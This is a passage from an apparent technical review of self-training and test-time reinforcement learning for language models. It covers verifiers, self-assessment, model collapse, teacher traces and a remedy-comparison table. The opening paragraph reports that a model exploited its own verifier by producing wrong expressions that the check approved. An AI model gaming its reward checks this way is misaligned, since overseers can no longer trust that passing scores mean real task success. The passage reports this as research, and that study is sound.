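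Both models kept improving and did much better than when they were rewarded for confident text. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. He and colleagues think it fell because the model exploited the verifier by writing wrong expressions that its own check would approve. They take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning to solve the problems.

The second conclusion is sound mainly because the share of correct expressions kept rising throughout. The recovery alone could occur without any improvement in checking. In this invented example, the verifier always approves 90% of correct expressions:

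| Stage | Expressions that are correct | Wrong expressions approved | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20% | 40% | 66% |
| dip | 25% | 80% | 38% |
| recovery | 60% | 80% | 62% |

The verifier is as easy to fool in the last stage as in the one before, but the model writes fewer wrong expressions. The model can still learn because correct expressions pass slightly more often than wrong ones. If both passed equally often, the reward would not favour solving the problem.

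How well the checking worked also depended on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The version tuned to follow instructions succeeded with both, with accuracy rising from above 60% to above 80%.

A model's judgement of its own answer counts as outside information only when the check includes a step that the original answer didn't depend on. In Countdown, the numbers and the target are in the prompt, so evaluating the model's expression can expose an error however confident the model was. When a model rechecks its answer to a question of fact, it usually relies on the same memory as before. Gwern's example is the grammatical gender of French nouns, which a model can't work out by thinking longer if it never learned it.

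*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* offers some support for this distinction. When the models wrote their own checking programs instead of using a separate coding model's, Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its gain on AIME. It scored 39.8%, compared with 40.0% with the separate coding model and 36.4% with ordinary TTRL. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also kept most of its gain, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept less than a fifth. A capable model can therefore write the checking program itself, as long as something else runs it.

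Unaided self-assessment is weaker. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's predictions of whether it would answer correctly with the average prediction of many models. The average was better in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal. This is another reason to choose a judge from a different model family, though such a judge can't reveal errors that all the models share.

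### Mixing in traces by people or other models

Adding human-written data is a well-supported remedy for model collapse. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which even a small reserve of real data stabilised repeated training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that mixing real and synthetic data is safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. A proportion that works for ordinary prose may therefore fail for reasoning traces.

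In a reasoning loop, human solutions are most valuable for problems where none of the model's samples are correct. But experts skip steps that a model may need. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) has a model fill the gaps while looking at the expert's solution. With models that normally reflect at length, this produced traces with fewer self-corrections, because having the solution reduced the model's need to check itself. STaR's rationalization has a similar weakness. To preserve the model's usual way of reasoning, the paper lets the model write unaided for as long as possible and brings in a guided version only when necessary.

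Traces from a stronger model are cheaper, but *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) notes that small models don't always benefit from them. They also carry the other model's biases. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) divides these into a part that all language models share and a part specific to each teacher, such as a preferred format or a typical kind of false statement. If the specific parts are independent, the expected squared bias with m teachers is

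shared part + (specific part)/m.

If both parts equal 1, the total is 2 with one teacher and 1.25 with four, but it never falls below 1, however many teachers are added. Real teachers probably do worse, because many models learn from similar text or from one another's outputs.

Outside traces also don't guarantee variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) trained models with several sets of correct solutions from other models, and some sets were much more varied than others. The trained models did well on familiar kinds of question, but their answers varied little whichever set they had used. The solutions appeared in training only as examples in the prompt of a teacher copy of the model, so fine-tuning on them directly might preserve more variety. With either method, it is worth measuring the variety of both the training data and the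 trained model's outputs.

### Matching the remedy to the bias

The experiments mostly measured accuracy, so many of the entries on methods and style in this table are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | What it requires | Wrong answers the model favours | Narrow range of methods | Style of the generating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed pseudo-labels | one vote before training | prevents one answer from taking over, but keeps the first vote's errors | little protection | no effect |
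| masking the answer tokens | no labels | prevents collapse, but still rewards wrong majorities | reduces the loss | no effect |
| CoRE | no labels | can rescue a correct minority if it is more confident | may favour common methods | may favour common wording |
| TRUER's rectifier | answers to between 30 and 130 questions in the experiments with reported totals | corrects many wrong majorities | helps keep rare correct answers | may favour wording the rectifier scores highly |
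| lightweight verifier | 200 answers, plus some for validation | removes many errors, but may share the model's blind spots | may favour familiar methods | may favour familiar wording |
| tool-verified voting | a code interpreter and a model that can write checks | corrects some calculation errors, but few misreadings | can help a correct minority survive | little effect |
| formal checkers | a task with a precise specification | rejects anything that breaks the specification | accepts any valid method, but doesn't reward variety | little effect |
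| traces by people or other models | a source of good solutions | can teach answers the model never finds | can add methods, though training may lose them again | dilutes the model's style, but imports the source's |
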